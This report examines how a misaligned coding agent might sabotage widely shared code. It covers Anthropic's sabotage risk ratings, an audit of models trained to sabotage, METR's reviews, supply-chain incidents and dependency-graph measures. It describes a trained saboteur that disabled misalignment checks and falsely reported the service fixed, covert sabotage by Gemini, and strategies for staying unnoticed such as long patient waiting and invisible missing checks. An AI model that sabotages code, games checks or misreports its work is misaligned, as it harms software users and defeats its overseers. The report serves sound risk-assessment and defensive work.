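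Anthropic's rating concerns catastrophes, so none of this refutes it. An edit that disrupts forty applications is much less serious than one that misdirects a whole safety programme, and a model might need several tries to find a place where a single edit could do that. To cause more ordinary damage, though, an agent needs fewer edits and perhaps less insight, since a dependency graph already shows which library everything uses. When a pathway needs fewer or simpler actions, Anthropic says it gives less weight to its general findings about aims and abilities and more to safeguards specific to that pathway.

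Some of those safeguards are stronger for important code. Anthropic says it reviews security-relevant code much more consistently than code for early-stage research. It also limits and monitors network traffic, which may stop someone from using a backdoor even if reviewers miss it. A later section covers the evidence on how much protection review gives, but 20% could well be too low for carefully guarded code.

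A component can have many dependents without counting as security-relevant. Most teams would probably give a password library extra scrutiny, but they might not do the same for a widely used date library. In February, a person had to review every change before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, and an automated reviewer could comment on a change but not block it. This may have changed, as thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews.

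Anthropic also expects that it could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage if it notices reasonably quickly. A team can restore the old code and rerun an experiment. In August, the company applied its main argument about repeated attempts only to reversible threats. It dealt separately with irreversible ones, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

A public library falls between the two, because its maintainers can withdraw a bad release but can't make every project that depends on it update or recover data that has already leaked. Anthropic said in August that it believed it could limit the harm from backdoors and would invest what was necessary if required. thezvi wanted a commitment that specified what would count as "required" and what the company would then do.

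### Auditing models trained to sabotage

If one edit may be enough to sabotage the code, it matters more to know whether the model aims to sabotage. Anthropic audits its models for such aims before release. An automated auditing agent puts the model through many simulated situations and scores its behaviour, and a researcher examines the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of this audit on models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic.

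The researchers began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been given internal knowledge of Anthropic. They instructed it to sabotage the company's work and collected its responses, then removed the instructions and its private reasoning and trained other models on what was left. These models learned to sabotage without being told to. The researchers made three such models, using different instructions and training material, and included two benign models for comparison.

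In one simulated task, a saboteur had to repair a crashing service that checked the outputs of AI models for signs of deception and other misbehaviour. It disabled the checks for misalignment and reported that the service was fixed. In a real codebase, the edits would have removed a safeguard against other models as well.

The auditor, a researcher who also works on Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which were which. He had about 2,100 transcripts, generated from about 700 starting instructions. He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

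Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the warnings were lost when it combined thousands of results. Many of the other transcripts, including those from the benign models, contained erratic behaviour that raised the averages. The researcher found the missing evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated scores would have been enough if the saboteurs had been compared with the ordinary version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better than either benign model.

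This is good evidence that an audit with a human reader can find a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. The audit found examples from models that committed flagrant sabotage less than 1% of the time in tests on ordinary users' coding sessions. But the researchers had not trained the models to conceal their aim, recognise tests, or limit themselves to sabotage that could pass for poor work. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. A model that behaved well for months while waiting for one valuable edit would be a much harder test.

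### METR's reviews

The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument several times. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the "very low" rating for Opus 4 and with Anthropic's conclusions about both code pathways. It disagreed mainly about reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this didn't rule out simple, "instinctual" reasoning about misaligned goals, but considered it unlikely and didn't think it created a significant risk.

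The objection matters more for shared components, because a harmful one-line edit may not require complicated reasoning. Anthropic later conceded a similar point about models that deliberately do poor work. When the context makes it obvious how to do so, a model might not write anything about it, and a monitor that reads its reasoning would find nothing.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which was nearly identical to the sabotage part of the February risk report. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using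 Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's separate ratings of the risks from AI speeding up research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements don't directly concern sabotaged code, but they show that METR is willing to dispute Anthropic's conclusions.

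Its access has varied, though. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review of the August section as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions.

### From "very low" to "low"

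Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

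thezvi disagrees and would lean towards "medium". He points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as low, so the total could hardly be lower than that. He also notes that no strict definition separates the three labels. The change therefore tells readers that Anthropic had lost some confidence, but it doesn't tell them how much more likely sabotage had become.

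The incidents bear on sabotaged code mainly because they cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. In its own evaluations, models had open internet access by mistake 141,006 times, and some of them attacked real systems. As thezvi points out, Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective search. Because the incidents happened in evaluations, they don't directly measure how well Anthropic monitors its everyday coding. But the argument for a low risk rating depends on somebody noticing at least one attempt while there is still time to act, and nobody noticed these incidents in time.

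The August rating also came before Anthropic had examined the transcripts from AISI's July incident. Anthropic published its assessment of them in October.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When Anthropic published its pilot report in October 2025, Bowman and colleagues said they knew of no other leading AI developer that had published a complete case covering the risks from a model's misaligned goals, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Their statement covers OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to that date, but either company may have published one since.

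Anthropic's ratings can't substitute for a missing rating of another company's agent. Anthropic said in February that its "very low" rating would hold across the industry, but only if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in the simulated AI lab described earlier, so a team using Gemini has a reason to ask for evidence about Gemini itself.

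## How much harm one bad change to shared code has done

Anthropic's ratings concern catastrophes, and no fault in shared code has yet caused one. But some faults have cost billions of dollars, and one let foreign spies into US government departments. As far as anyone has reported, people caused all the incidents below, by mistake or on purpose. The incidents are still a useful guide to what a misaligned coding agent could do with one bad edit, because a faulty line spreads to the software that depends on it in the same way whoever wrote it.

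The number of people or machines that received a faulty version measures exposure. Harm is what they lost as a result, such as money, data or working time. Public figures mostly describe exposure, because registries count downloads automatically while victims often keep their losses private.

The table lists accidents first, then attacks. A dash means that the accounts discussed below don't give the information.

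| Incident | Change | Exposure | Known harm | Time before anyone noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (2014) | One missing check in a new feature | 2.0 million servers, two days after disclosure | Thefts of data; no reliable total | 2 years | A Google researcher and the firm Codenomicon |
| left-pad (2016) | Removal of an 11-line package | Many thousands of projects | 2.5 hours of failed builds | Minutes | npm and its users |
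| Log4Shell (2021) | One feature added in 2013 | Millions of applications | Break-ins; no reliable total | 8 years | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud |
| CrowdStrike (July 2024) | One configuration file | 8.5 million computers | All 8.5 million crashed; losses in the billions of dollars | Minutes | Customers and CrowdStrike |
| event-stream (2018) | One added dependency | About 2 million downloads a week | No confirmed theft | About 2 months | A student |
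| SolarWinds (2020) | About 4,000 lines | Up to 18,000 organisations | 9 US agencies and about 100 companies broken into | 9 months | FireEye, one of the victims |
| xz Utils (2024) | Two tampered releases | Mostly test editions of Linux | None known | 5 weeks | A Microsoft engineer |
| debug and chalk (September 2025) | 18 tampered packages | About 1 in 10 cloud environments | About $1,000 stolen at most | Under 2 hours | Security firms and users |
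| LiteLLM (March 2026) | Two tampered releases | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads | Stolen files linked to about 2,500 organisations | 1 hour 19 minutes | Users |
| axios (March 2026) | One added dependency | About 3 hours of downloads | Infections; no total | Under 3 hours | – |
| keyv and ChainDrop (August 2026) | Over 400 tampered packages | – | At least six companies affected | Same day | Elastic and other security firms |

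### Accidents

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A contributor wrote a feature for keeping connections open, and neither he nor the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it noticed that one check was missing. OpenSSL released the feature in March 2012. For the next two years, outsiders could read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found the feature switched on at 17.5% of encrypted sites. Those sites used about half a million certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity.

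OpenSSL announced the fault and a fix in April 2014. Two days later, about 2.0 million servers were still vulnerable, according to a research estimate reported by Threatpost. Sites also had to replace their encryption keys and certificates after updating the software, because anyone who had already copied a key could keep using it. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Canada's tax agency, one of the confirmed victims, lost about 900 people's social insurance numbers.

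In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute over the name of one of his npm packages and withdrew all 273 of his packages without warning. One of them was left-pad, which adds characters to the beginning of a piece of text and was 11 lines long, according to InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016). Programmers' tools failed hundreds of times a minute as they tried to fetch the missing package. Koçulu meant to remove his code, but the damage to other people's projects seems to have been a side effect. Software that was already installed kept running, so the main harm was programmers' lost time.

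Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that Podder and colleagues say is part of millions of Java applications. It came from a feature that Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted in 2013. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported that outsiders could use the feature to take control of a server. Criminals and government hackers began exploiting the flaw within days of its disclosure. In July 2022, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board said it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. But one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

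CrowdStrike's accident did the most measurable damage. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its security software. The file used a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20, and the computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

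An agent trying to disrupt as many machines as possible would have trouble doing more with one file than this accident did. But everyone knew about the fault within minutes, so the accident is a poor model for sabotage meant to go unnoticed.

### Attacks before 2026

In 2018 a developer handed over event-stream, an npm package he had written but no longer used, to a volunteer he didn't know. The volunteer added a dependency that later carried code aimed at users of one bitcoin wallet. A student found the code in November while tracing an odd warning message.

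SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the system that built this software and added a backdoor to the official updates released from March 2020. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the added code was about 4,000 lines long. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a breach of its own systems.

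A person or group using the name Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years on xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux, and became a maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine were about half a second slower than usual and traced the delay to xz. Most of the Linux editions that had adopted the backdoored releases were still in testing.

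Jia Tan acted much like the agent imagined earlier, which does good work for months while waiting for the chance to make one valuable edit. Other attackers have copied this approach. In July 2026 AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* described people who publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months, fixing bugs as other projects come to depend on it, before using it in an attack.

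In September 2025 attackers deceived the maintainer of debug and chalk, two small packages that much JavaScript software uses, and published versions of these and 16 other packages with code meant to steal cryptocurrency. Users and security firms noticed, and the tampered versions were gone in about two hours. Later that month a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

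### The attacks of 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that connects applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions on PyPI that stole passwords and access keys. They had gained publishing access through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. In the same campaign, attackers also tampered with the telnyx package.

PyPI's incident report, published in April, counted over 119,000 downloads of the tampered LiteLLM versions. The first of 13 user reports arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the project a little over an hour later. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a lower count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The totals differ mainly because the two counts use different figures for how long the versions were available. The download rates are similar, at about 1,000 a minute in Hnyk's count and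 about 800 in PyPI's.

LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it came from a rebuilt publishing system with stronger checks. Seven months later, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub credentials both to submit malicious packages and to approve them.

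A week after the first LiteLLM attack, on 31 March, two tampered versions of axios appeared on npm. Axios, which JavaScript programmers use to send requests over the web, is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. The bad versions were available for roughly three hours, according to HeroDevs' *The Axios Compromise* (2026). AWS has "medium confidence" that a single North Korean group carried out this attack, the one on debug and chalk, and a smaller one on a package called typo-crypto, based on shared methods, reused code and the servers involved. AWS thinks the group was after money and attacked popular packages because that was more efficient than attacking companies one by one.

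The largest npm attack of the year began on 4 August with keyv, a library for storing data. A program called ChainDrop, derived from Shai-Hulud, stole developers' credentials and used them to tamper with other packages they could publish. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages. The security company Integrity360 counted 2,251 versions of 452 packages and named six affected organisations, including Deliveroo and ServiceTitan.

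ChainDrop's reach depended on more than keyv's fan-in. A bad change normally spreads from a component to its dependents, but this one could also spread to a package that didn't depend on the compromised one, if someone had permission to publish both. A dependency graph doesn't record those permissions, so a team that used one to estimate the harm from a compromised package would miss this route.

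### How small the changes were

A short edit can accidentally do enormous harm. Heartbleed came from one missing check, and the CrowdStrike failure came from one file. The deliberate attacks were less clearly small. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports that the only change to axios itself was one added dependency, but that dependency was a separate malicious package. The SolarWinds attackers needed thousands of lines of code.

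Most of the attackers also avoided the review that a coding agent's work would normally receive. Microsoft found that many of the malicious ChainDrop releases had no matching change in the public source code, so there was no pull request for anyone to review. These attacks therefore provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would catch a bad edit by an agent with legitimate access to the code.

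Heartbleed is a closer match for that kind of sabotage, although it was an accident. A regular contributor submitted a plausible change with an ordinary purpose, and an experienced developer reviewed and approved it. If a misaligned agent had deliberately left out the same check, the consequences for OpenSSL's users would have been the same, and the flaw might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

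### From exposure to harm

SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 organisations received its tampered update. In February 2021 the White House said that the attackers had then broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. That is roughly 0.6% of those exposed. The number of organisations that received the update is easy to confuse with the number broken into. Podder and colleagues, for instance, write that the attack "affected 18,000 organizations".

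The percentage was low mainly because the attackers were spies who chose only the few targets that interested them. Those targets included the Treasury and the Department of Justice, so the count of 109 greatly understates the damage. A different attacker with the same access could have disrupted thousands of the remaining organisations.

The contrast is even greater for debug and chalk. People downloaded the 18 affected packages more than two billion times a week. According to the security company Wiz, cited by AWS, the attack reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Yet estimates of the money stolen ran from under $50 to around $1,000. Engineers at thousands of companies then had to check whether they had installed the bad versions, and their time surely cost much more than the theft.

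Practically every computer that loaded CrowdStrike's file crashed, so nearly as many computers were harmed as were exposed. The share of exposed users who suffer harm can range from almost none to almost all, depending on what the fault does and, in an attack, on what the attacker wants.

Download counts also overstate exposure, which makes this harder to work out. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* gives keyv over 600 million downloads, but that figure covers the month before the attack and shows only how popular the package was. CSA's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a Singapore government advisory, lists just one bad version of keyv, so anyone who stayed on an older version was safe from it. Antipov's *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (2026), published on a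 Russian security news site, adds that one project often uses several of the affected packages, so adding up their downloads counts it several times. Automated build systems also download the same package repeatedly.

The best evidence of what happened to those exposed comes from the LiteLLM attack, because some of the stolen files were later found. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of normal LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically, so the others were unaffected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock examined 433,909 files and linked them to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organisations.

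Even these figures are easy to misread. eSecurity Planet also reports CloudSEK's estimate that 434,000 automated build pipelines may have been exposed, but that appears to be the number of files. Hudson Rock connected only 118,829 of the files to build machines, and one pipeline could have produced several. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that CloudSEK's totals "are not a victim count". A company whose key was in the files had lost control of it, but someone would still have had to use the key to do further damage.

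Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack. Others remained at risk long after PyPI removed the bad versions. TechRadar reports that in August the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, even though the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

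Someone responsible for a shared component can roughly estimate the harm from a bad release by multiplying the number of dependents that would install it before it was withdrawn, the share of those for which the fault would matter, and the average loss per affected dependent. Suppose that half of the forty applications using the hypothetical date library would install the bad version, that the wrong date would matter in 80% of those, and that each would cost $5,000 to fix. The expected loss is 40 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $80,000, compared with $5,000 if the same fault were in one application's own code.

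The average is the weak point of this calculation. If one of the forty applications runs a hospital's drug schedule, that application could account for nearly all the harm, as a few government departments did in the SolarWinds case. A team should therefore assess its most sensitive dependents separately.

### Whether wide use brings earlier discovery

Programmers have long argued that popular code is safer because more people can notice its faults. The software developer Eric Raymond famously wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If he is right, an agent that sabotaged a widely shared component would have less time to do damage before someone noticed than an agent that sabotaged an obscure one.

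The npm attacks partly support this. The tampered axios release lasted about three hours. AWS attributes the tampering with typo-crypto to the same group. That tampering dated from March 2025, and Amazon found it only when it looked into the group's history after the axios attack a year later. AWS saw few downloads of typo-crypto and thinks the group used it for practice. Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026) describes a longer case, in which attackers published eight malicious packages from August 2023 onwards and security researchers reported them in October 2026.

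Early discovery doesn't necessarily mean less exposure, however. Suppose a component has n users, each with the same small chance p of noticing a fault on any given day. Someone will then notice it after about 1/(np) days on average. With ten times as many users, discovery comes ten times sooner, but ten times as many people use the faulty code each day until then. The average exposure before discovery is therefore about n × 1/(np), or 1/p user-days, regardless of the number of users.

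A popular package can expose more people in a few hours than an obscure one does in years. Arghire's eight packages were downloaded about 40,000 times in roughly three years, while the tampered versions of LiteLLM were downloaded between 47,000 and 119,000 times in a few hours at most. Two cases can't establish a rule, and many downloads of little-used packages come from automated scanners.

The calculation also leaves out the delay between discovery and removal, which does more harm when the code is popular. PyPI took 1 hour and 12 minutes to block LiteLLM after the first report. If people downloaded the bad versions at a steady rate, nearly half of the 119,000 downloads came during that delay. A similar delay for a package with a hundredth of the users would have added only a few hundred downloads.

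Heartbleed and Log4Shell are the main evidence against Raymond's argument. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for years, as Log4Shell was in Log4j. Millions of people depended on these libraries, but very few read the source code, and the faults did nothing visible in normal use. The p in the calculation was therefore close to zero for almost every user, and multiplying it by millions of users made little difference. OpenSSL had one full-time developer when Heartbleed was discovered.

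The faults that people quickly noticed had visible effects. Missing packages stopped builds, and CrowdStrike's file crashed computers. The LiteLLM attackers made a programming mistake that also crashed computers, and Trend Micro, which writes "We got lucky," says this is how the industry noticed. xz is perhaps the best example of wide use helping to expose a fault, since so many people run Linux that one of them, Freund, happened to be measuring login times on a machine with the new version. But Freund was an expert doing unusually careful tests, and a typical user would probably have ignored a half-second delay.

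A saboteur who wanted to remain unnoticed would therefore choose a fault with no visible effect in normal use, such as a missing check, which makes no difference until somebody supplies input that the check should have rejected. The component's popularity would then do little to protect its users, and their team would have to rely on someone reading the code or testing it for that weakness. If the agent instead corrupted the dates on invoices, customers would complain, and they would complain sooner if more applications used the date library.

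### Faults that nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered, which makes the typical time to discovery look shorter than it is, especially for recent years. If attackers had tampered with twenty packages in 2024, and users noticed ten within a day but the other ten only in 2030, someone studying the subject in 2026 would know of only the first ten and would conclude that tampering usually lasts less than a day. Similarly, a fault from 2024 that takes as long to find as Log4Shell did would still be unknown in 2026.

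The same problem affects estimates of harm. After Heartbleed, researchers searched recorded internet traffic for earlier attacks. BetaNews' *Heartbleed bug not exploited before disclosure* (2014) reports that they found none before the announcement and that the first came less than 22 hours after it. In the months that followed, they saw attackers target 217 machines and succeed against 12. The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because the researchers had traffic from only four sites and the full recordings began in November 2013, when the fault was already 20 months old. They would have missed anyone who used it sparingly in 2012.

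Deliberate faults that look like ordinary bugs are probably the most undercounted. A maintainer who finds a missing check usually adds it and publishes a new version, and few would have reason to ask whether the author left it out deliberately. Some successful sabotage may therefore already appear in public lists of vulnerabilities as a mistake. It is equally possible that there is none, and the incidents above aren't enough to tell.

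Past discoveries may also be a poor guide to future ones. AWS says that people used to recognise many malicious packages by their clumsy English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier attacks. Attackers can now use AI to write clean code with convincing explanations. A coding agent that wanted to sabotage a library would already have that ability.

These gaps rule out any reliable estimate of how often a bad change to shared code does serious harm. The known incidents show only how much harm such a change can do. One faulty file has cost large companies billions of dollars in a day, and a missing check has left much of the web open to attack for two years.

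## Measuring how much depends on a component

Any estimate of the harm from a bad release starts with the number of dependents. A program can count them by starting at one component in the dependency graph, listing everything that uses it, then everything that uses those, and continuing until it finds nothing new. The counting is routine, but it is harder to choose a measure that matches the harm the team is worried about and to make sure the graph includes every dependency.

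### A worked example

Suppose a company runs three applications, Shop, Billing and Reports, which rely on four libraries. Mailer sends emails, Calendar draws calendars, Date formats dates, and Zones holds a table of time zones. Shop and Billing each use Mailer and Calendar. Reports uses only Mailer. Calendar uses Date, and Date uses Zones.

| Component | Direct fan-in | Transitive fan-in | Applications among its dependents | Betweenness | PageRank |
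|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Billing, Reports (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Mailer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Calendar | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.040 |
| Date | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.055 |
| Zones | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.068 |

Mailer has the highest direct fan-in because all three applications use it. Direct fan-in is most useful for planning ordinary maintenance, since it shows how many components a programmer might have to edit after changing how Mailer works.

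For faults, transitive fan-in is usually better. Zones has only one direct dependent, but a wrong time zone could reach four components.

Transitive fan-in can mislead too. Two of the four dependents of Zones are libraries, which can harm customers only when an application runs them. A fault in Zones would reach two applications, compared with three for Mailer. A team mainly worried about its customers should therefore count applications.

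### Betweenness

Betweenness measures how often a component lies on the shortest paths between other components. Take every pair in which s depends on t, directly or through others. Write σ(s,t) for the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s,t|v) for the number of those that pass through v. Then

betweenness of v = Σ σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t)

where the sum covers all pairs in which neither s nor t is v. Calendar scores 4 because it lies on the only paths from Shop to Date, Shop to Zones, Billing to Date and Billing to Zones. Date scores 3, for the paths to Zones from Shop, Billing and Calendar.

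Zones scores 0 because it uses no other component, so no path continues through it. The date library in the forty-application system described earlier would also score 0 for the same reason. Ranking that system by betweenness would therefore put its most widely used component at the bottom, level with the applications.

Betweenness can also change when exposure doesn't. If Date used two more basic libraries, Calendar's betweenness would double from 4 to 8, but a fault in Calendar would still reach only Shop and Billing. If Shop began using Zones directly, the shortest path between them would bypass Date, and Date's score would fall from 3 to 2, even though a fault in Date would still reach Shop through Calendar.

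Betweenness is more useful for deciding where to stop a fault from spreading. Calendar's maintainers could accept new versions of Date only after checking them, which would protect both Shop and Billing from a bad release of Date.

### PageRank

Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages. Applied to software, it gives a component a high score if many components use it, especially if they have high scores themselves. Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025), in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, use the standard formula:

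PR(v) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ PR(u)/d(u)

N is the number of components, and the sum covers every component u that uses v directly. d(u) is the number of dependencies u has, and α is usually 0.85. Each component therefore gets the same minimum score and passes on 85% of its score to its dependencies in equal parts.

In the example, the minimum score is 0.15/7, or 0.0214. Nothing uses the applications, so they stay at that score. Shop and Billing each split their contribution between Mailer and Calendar, while Reports gives its whole contribution to Mailer. Mailer's score is 0.0214 + 0.85 × (0.0107 + 0.0107 + 0.0214), or 0.058. Zones scores highest because it is at the end of the chain from Calendar through Date. Many programs rescale the scores to add up to 1, which wouldn't change the order here.

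The splitting makes PageRank a poor estimate of exposure. If Reports used nine other libraries besides Mailer, Mailer would get a tenth of Reports' contribution and drop below Date in the ranking, even though a fault in Mailer would do Reports just as much damage as before. PageRank's main advantage is its speed on graphs with millions of components, where it can provide a first shortlist.

The choice of measure greatly affects which packages rank highest. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) ranks the packages on PyPI by PageRank and by its own measure, which multiplies transitive fan-in by a possible change in how well people maintain the package. Only 425 packages were in the top 730 of both rankings. Some of that disagreement comes from the maintenance scores, so PageRank and fan-in alone differ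 by less than this.

### Testing the measures against simulated failures

In *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) compared several measures by simulating failures. They call a component that depends on nothing, such as Zones or Mailer, an origin. They use "vulnerability" to mean the share of end products that fail when one link in the graph breaks, not a security flaw.

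One of their networks was Bioconductor, a collection of 2,030 packages for analysing biological data. They assumed that a package fails if it loses any dependency. Cutting one link then caused 442 packages to fail, including 342 of the 1,416 they had designated as end products. The link connected four origins to those 342 products. The number of origins doesn't affect how many products fail, but some traditional measures would multiply it by the number of products.

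The researchers then used each measure to choose the most important 5% of links from a partial view of the network. They compared the average loss from cutting those links with the largest loss possible from cutting the same number of links. In a network of physics citations, dropping the number of origins raised the average loss from 21% of the maximum to 94%. In Bioconductor, the one software network they tested, it rose only from 98.1% to 99.6%.

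Betweenness did much better when components could work without some of their inputs. In a river network where one surviving input was enough, it achieved 74% of the maximum, compared with 10% for counting end products. Software is usually closer to the strict assumption, because a program normally needs every package it declares. However, the simulation treated a package as failed when it could no longer be installed or rebuilt. A sabotaged package might install normally, and the harm would then depend on what the altered code did.

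Niu and colleagues also examined partial maps of networks, which are all that most companies have. In 1,620 simulated networks, tracing the dependencies of 7% of end products revealed 90% of the origins on average, but a stable ranking of the links required 88% of the products. In Bioconductor, tracing a fifth of the end products found only 48 of 91 origins. A company that maps its ten most important applications will learn what those ten rely on, but it may miss many basic components and shouldn't trust the ranking of the ones it finds.

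### What an npm package trusts

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of dependence on npm, but its data end in April 2018, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It analysed 676,539 packages, about 4.5 million dependencies and 199,327 maintainers. For each package, it counted the other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly (its transitive fan-in, which the paper calls package reach) and the packages it relies on.

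Someone who installed an average npm package implicitly trusted 79 other packages and the 39 maintainers who could publish new versions of them. The average package had fewer than three direct dependencies, so nearly all of that trust was indirect. The five most depended-on packages each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents. The event-stream package, which an attacker compromised in 2018, had 5,466 dependents, and 1,165 other packages had at least as many.

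The average reach of about 230 that Zimmermann and colleagues report needs caution. Each dependency links one package to another that it depends on, so the average number of dependents must equal the average number of dependencies. Averages of about 230 dependents and about 80 dependencies can't both describe the same graph.

The researchers also calculated each maintainer's reach, the number of distinct dependents across all the packages that person could publish. By 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. Twenty maintainers together could have reached more than half of npm. ChainDrop spread through publishing permissions, a risk that this measure partly captures and fan-in does not.

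A company could calculate the same figure for a coding agent, using its permission to edit code in place of publishing rights. In the worked example, an agent that can edit Mailer and Zones can affect all five other components. Adding the two fan-ins would give seven, because that counts Shop and Billing twice, as they depend on both libraries.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated what npm could gain by vetting its most influential maintainers, which would include confirming their identities, teaching them basic security and protecting their accounts. Vetting about 140 maintainers, fewer than one in a thousand, would halve the average number of unvetted maintainers a package relies on. Vetting around 600 could reduce that average to below five.

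The estimate assumes that vetting works perfectly, because the simulation stops counting a maintainer as a risk once npm has vetted them. Vetting would help most against stolen accounts. It might not have stopped Jia Tan, the maintainer who put a backdoor in xz Utils, and it would do little about a trusted maintainer who merges a coding agent's bad edit. Checking the code itself would address that, but even in 2018, checking one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would have meant reading over 100,000 changed lines.

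### Maven Central

Maven Central is the main public registry for Java libraries. Ogenrwot and colleagues started from an August 2024 snapshot with more than 600,000 libraries and 14 million releases. They chose the 5,000 libraries with the most incoming dependencies and included everything within two steps of them. The resulting graph had 1,397,519 points and 20,934,596 links.

None of the ten points with the highest PageRank were among the ten with the highest betweenness. For example, spring-core, part of a popular Java application framework, ranked second by betweenness but wasn't in the top ten by PageRank.

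Part of the disagreement comes from the structure of the graph, which includes both libraries and individual releases and links each library to its own releases. The ten points with the highest PageRank represent only three libraries. Six are one library and five of its releases, and three are releases of a second library. A team deciding which libraries to protect should merge the releases of each library before ranking, then look at releases separately when it needs to know who runs a faulty one.

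The sample also leaves out most of the registry. Even the ten data points that the study presents as the least used have more than 2,700 incoming links each, so the sample can't show what a typical Java library looks like.

JUnit, which programmers use to test Java code, had the seventh-highest PageRank. Finished applications normally don't include it, so a fault in JUnit would mostly affect programmers' computers and the machines that run their tests. The graph shows how many projects use JUnit but not where it runs.

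### How concentrated dependence is

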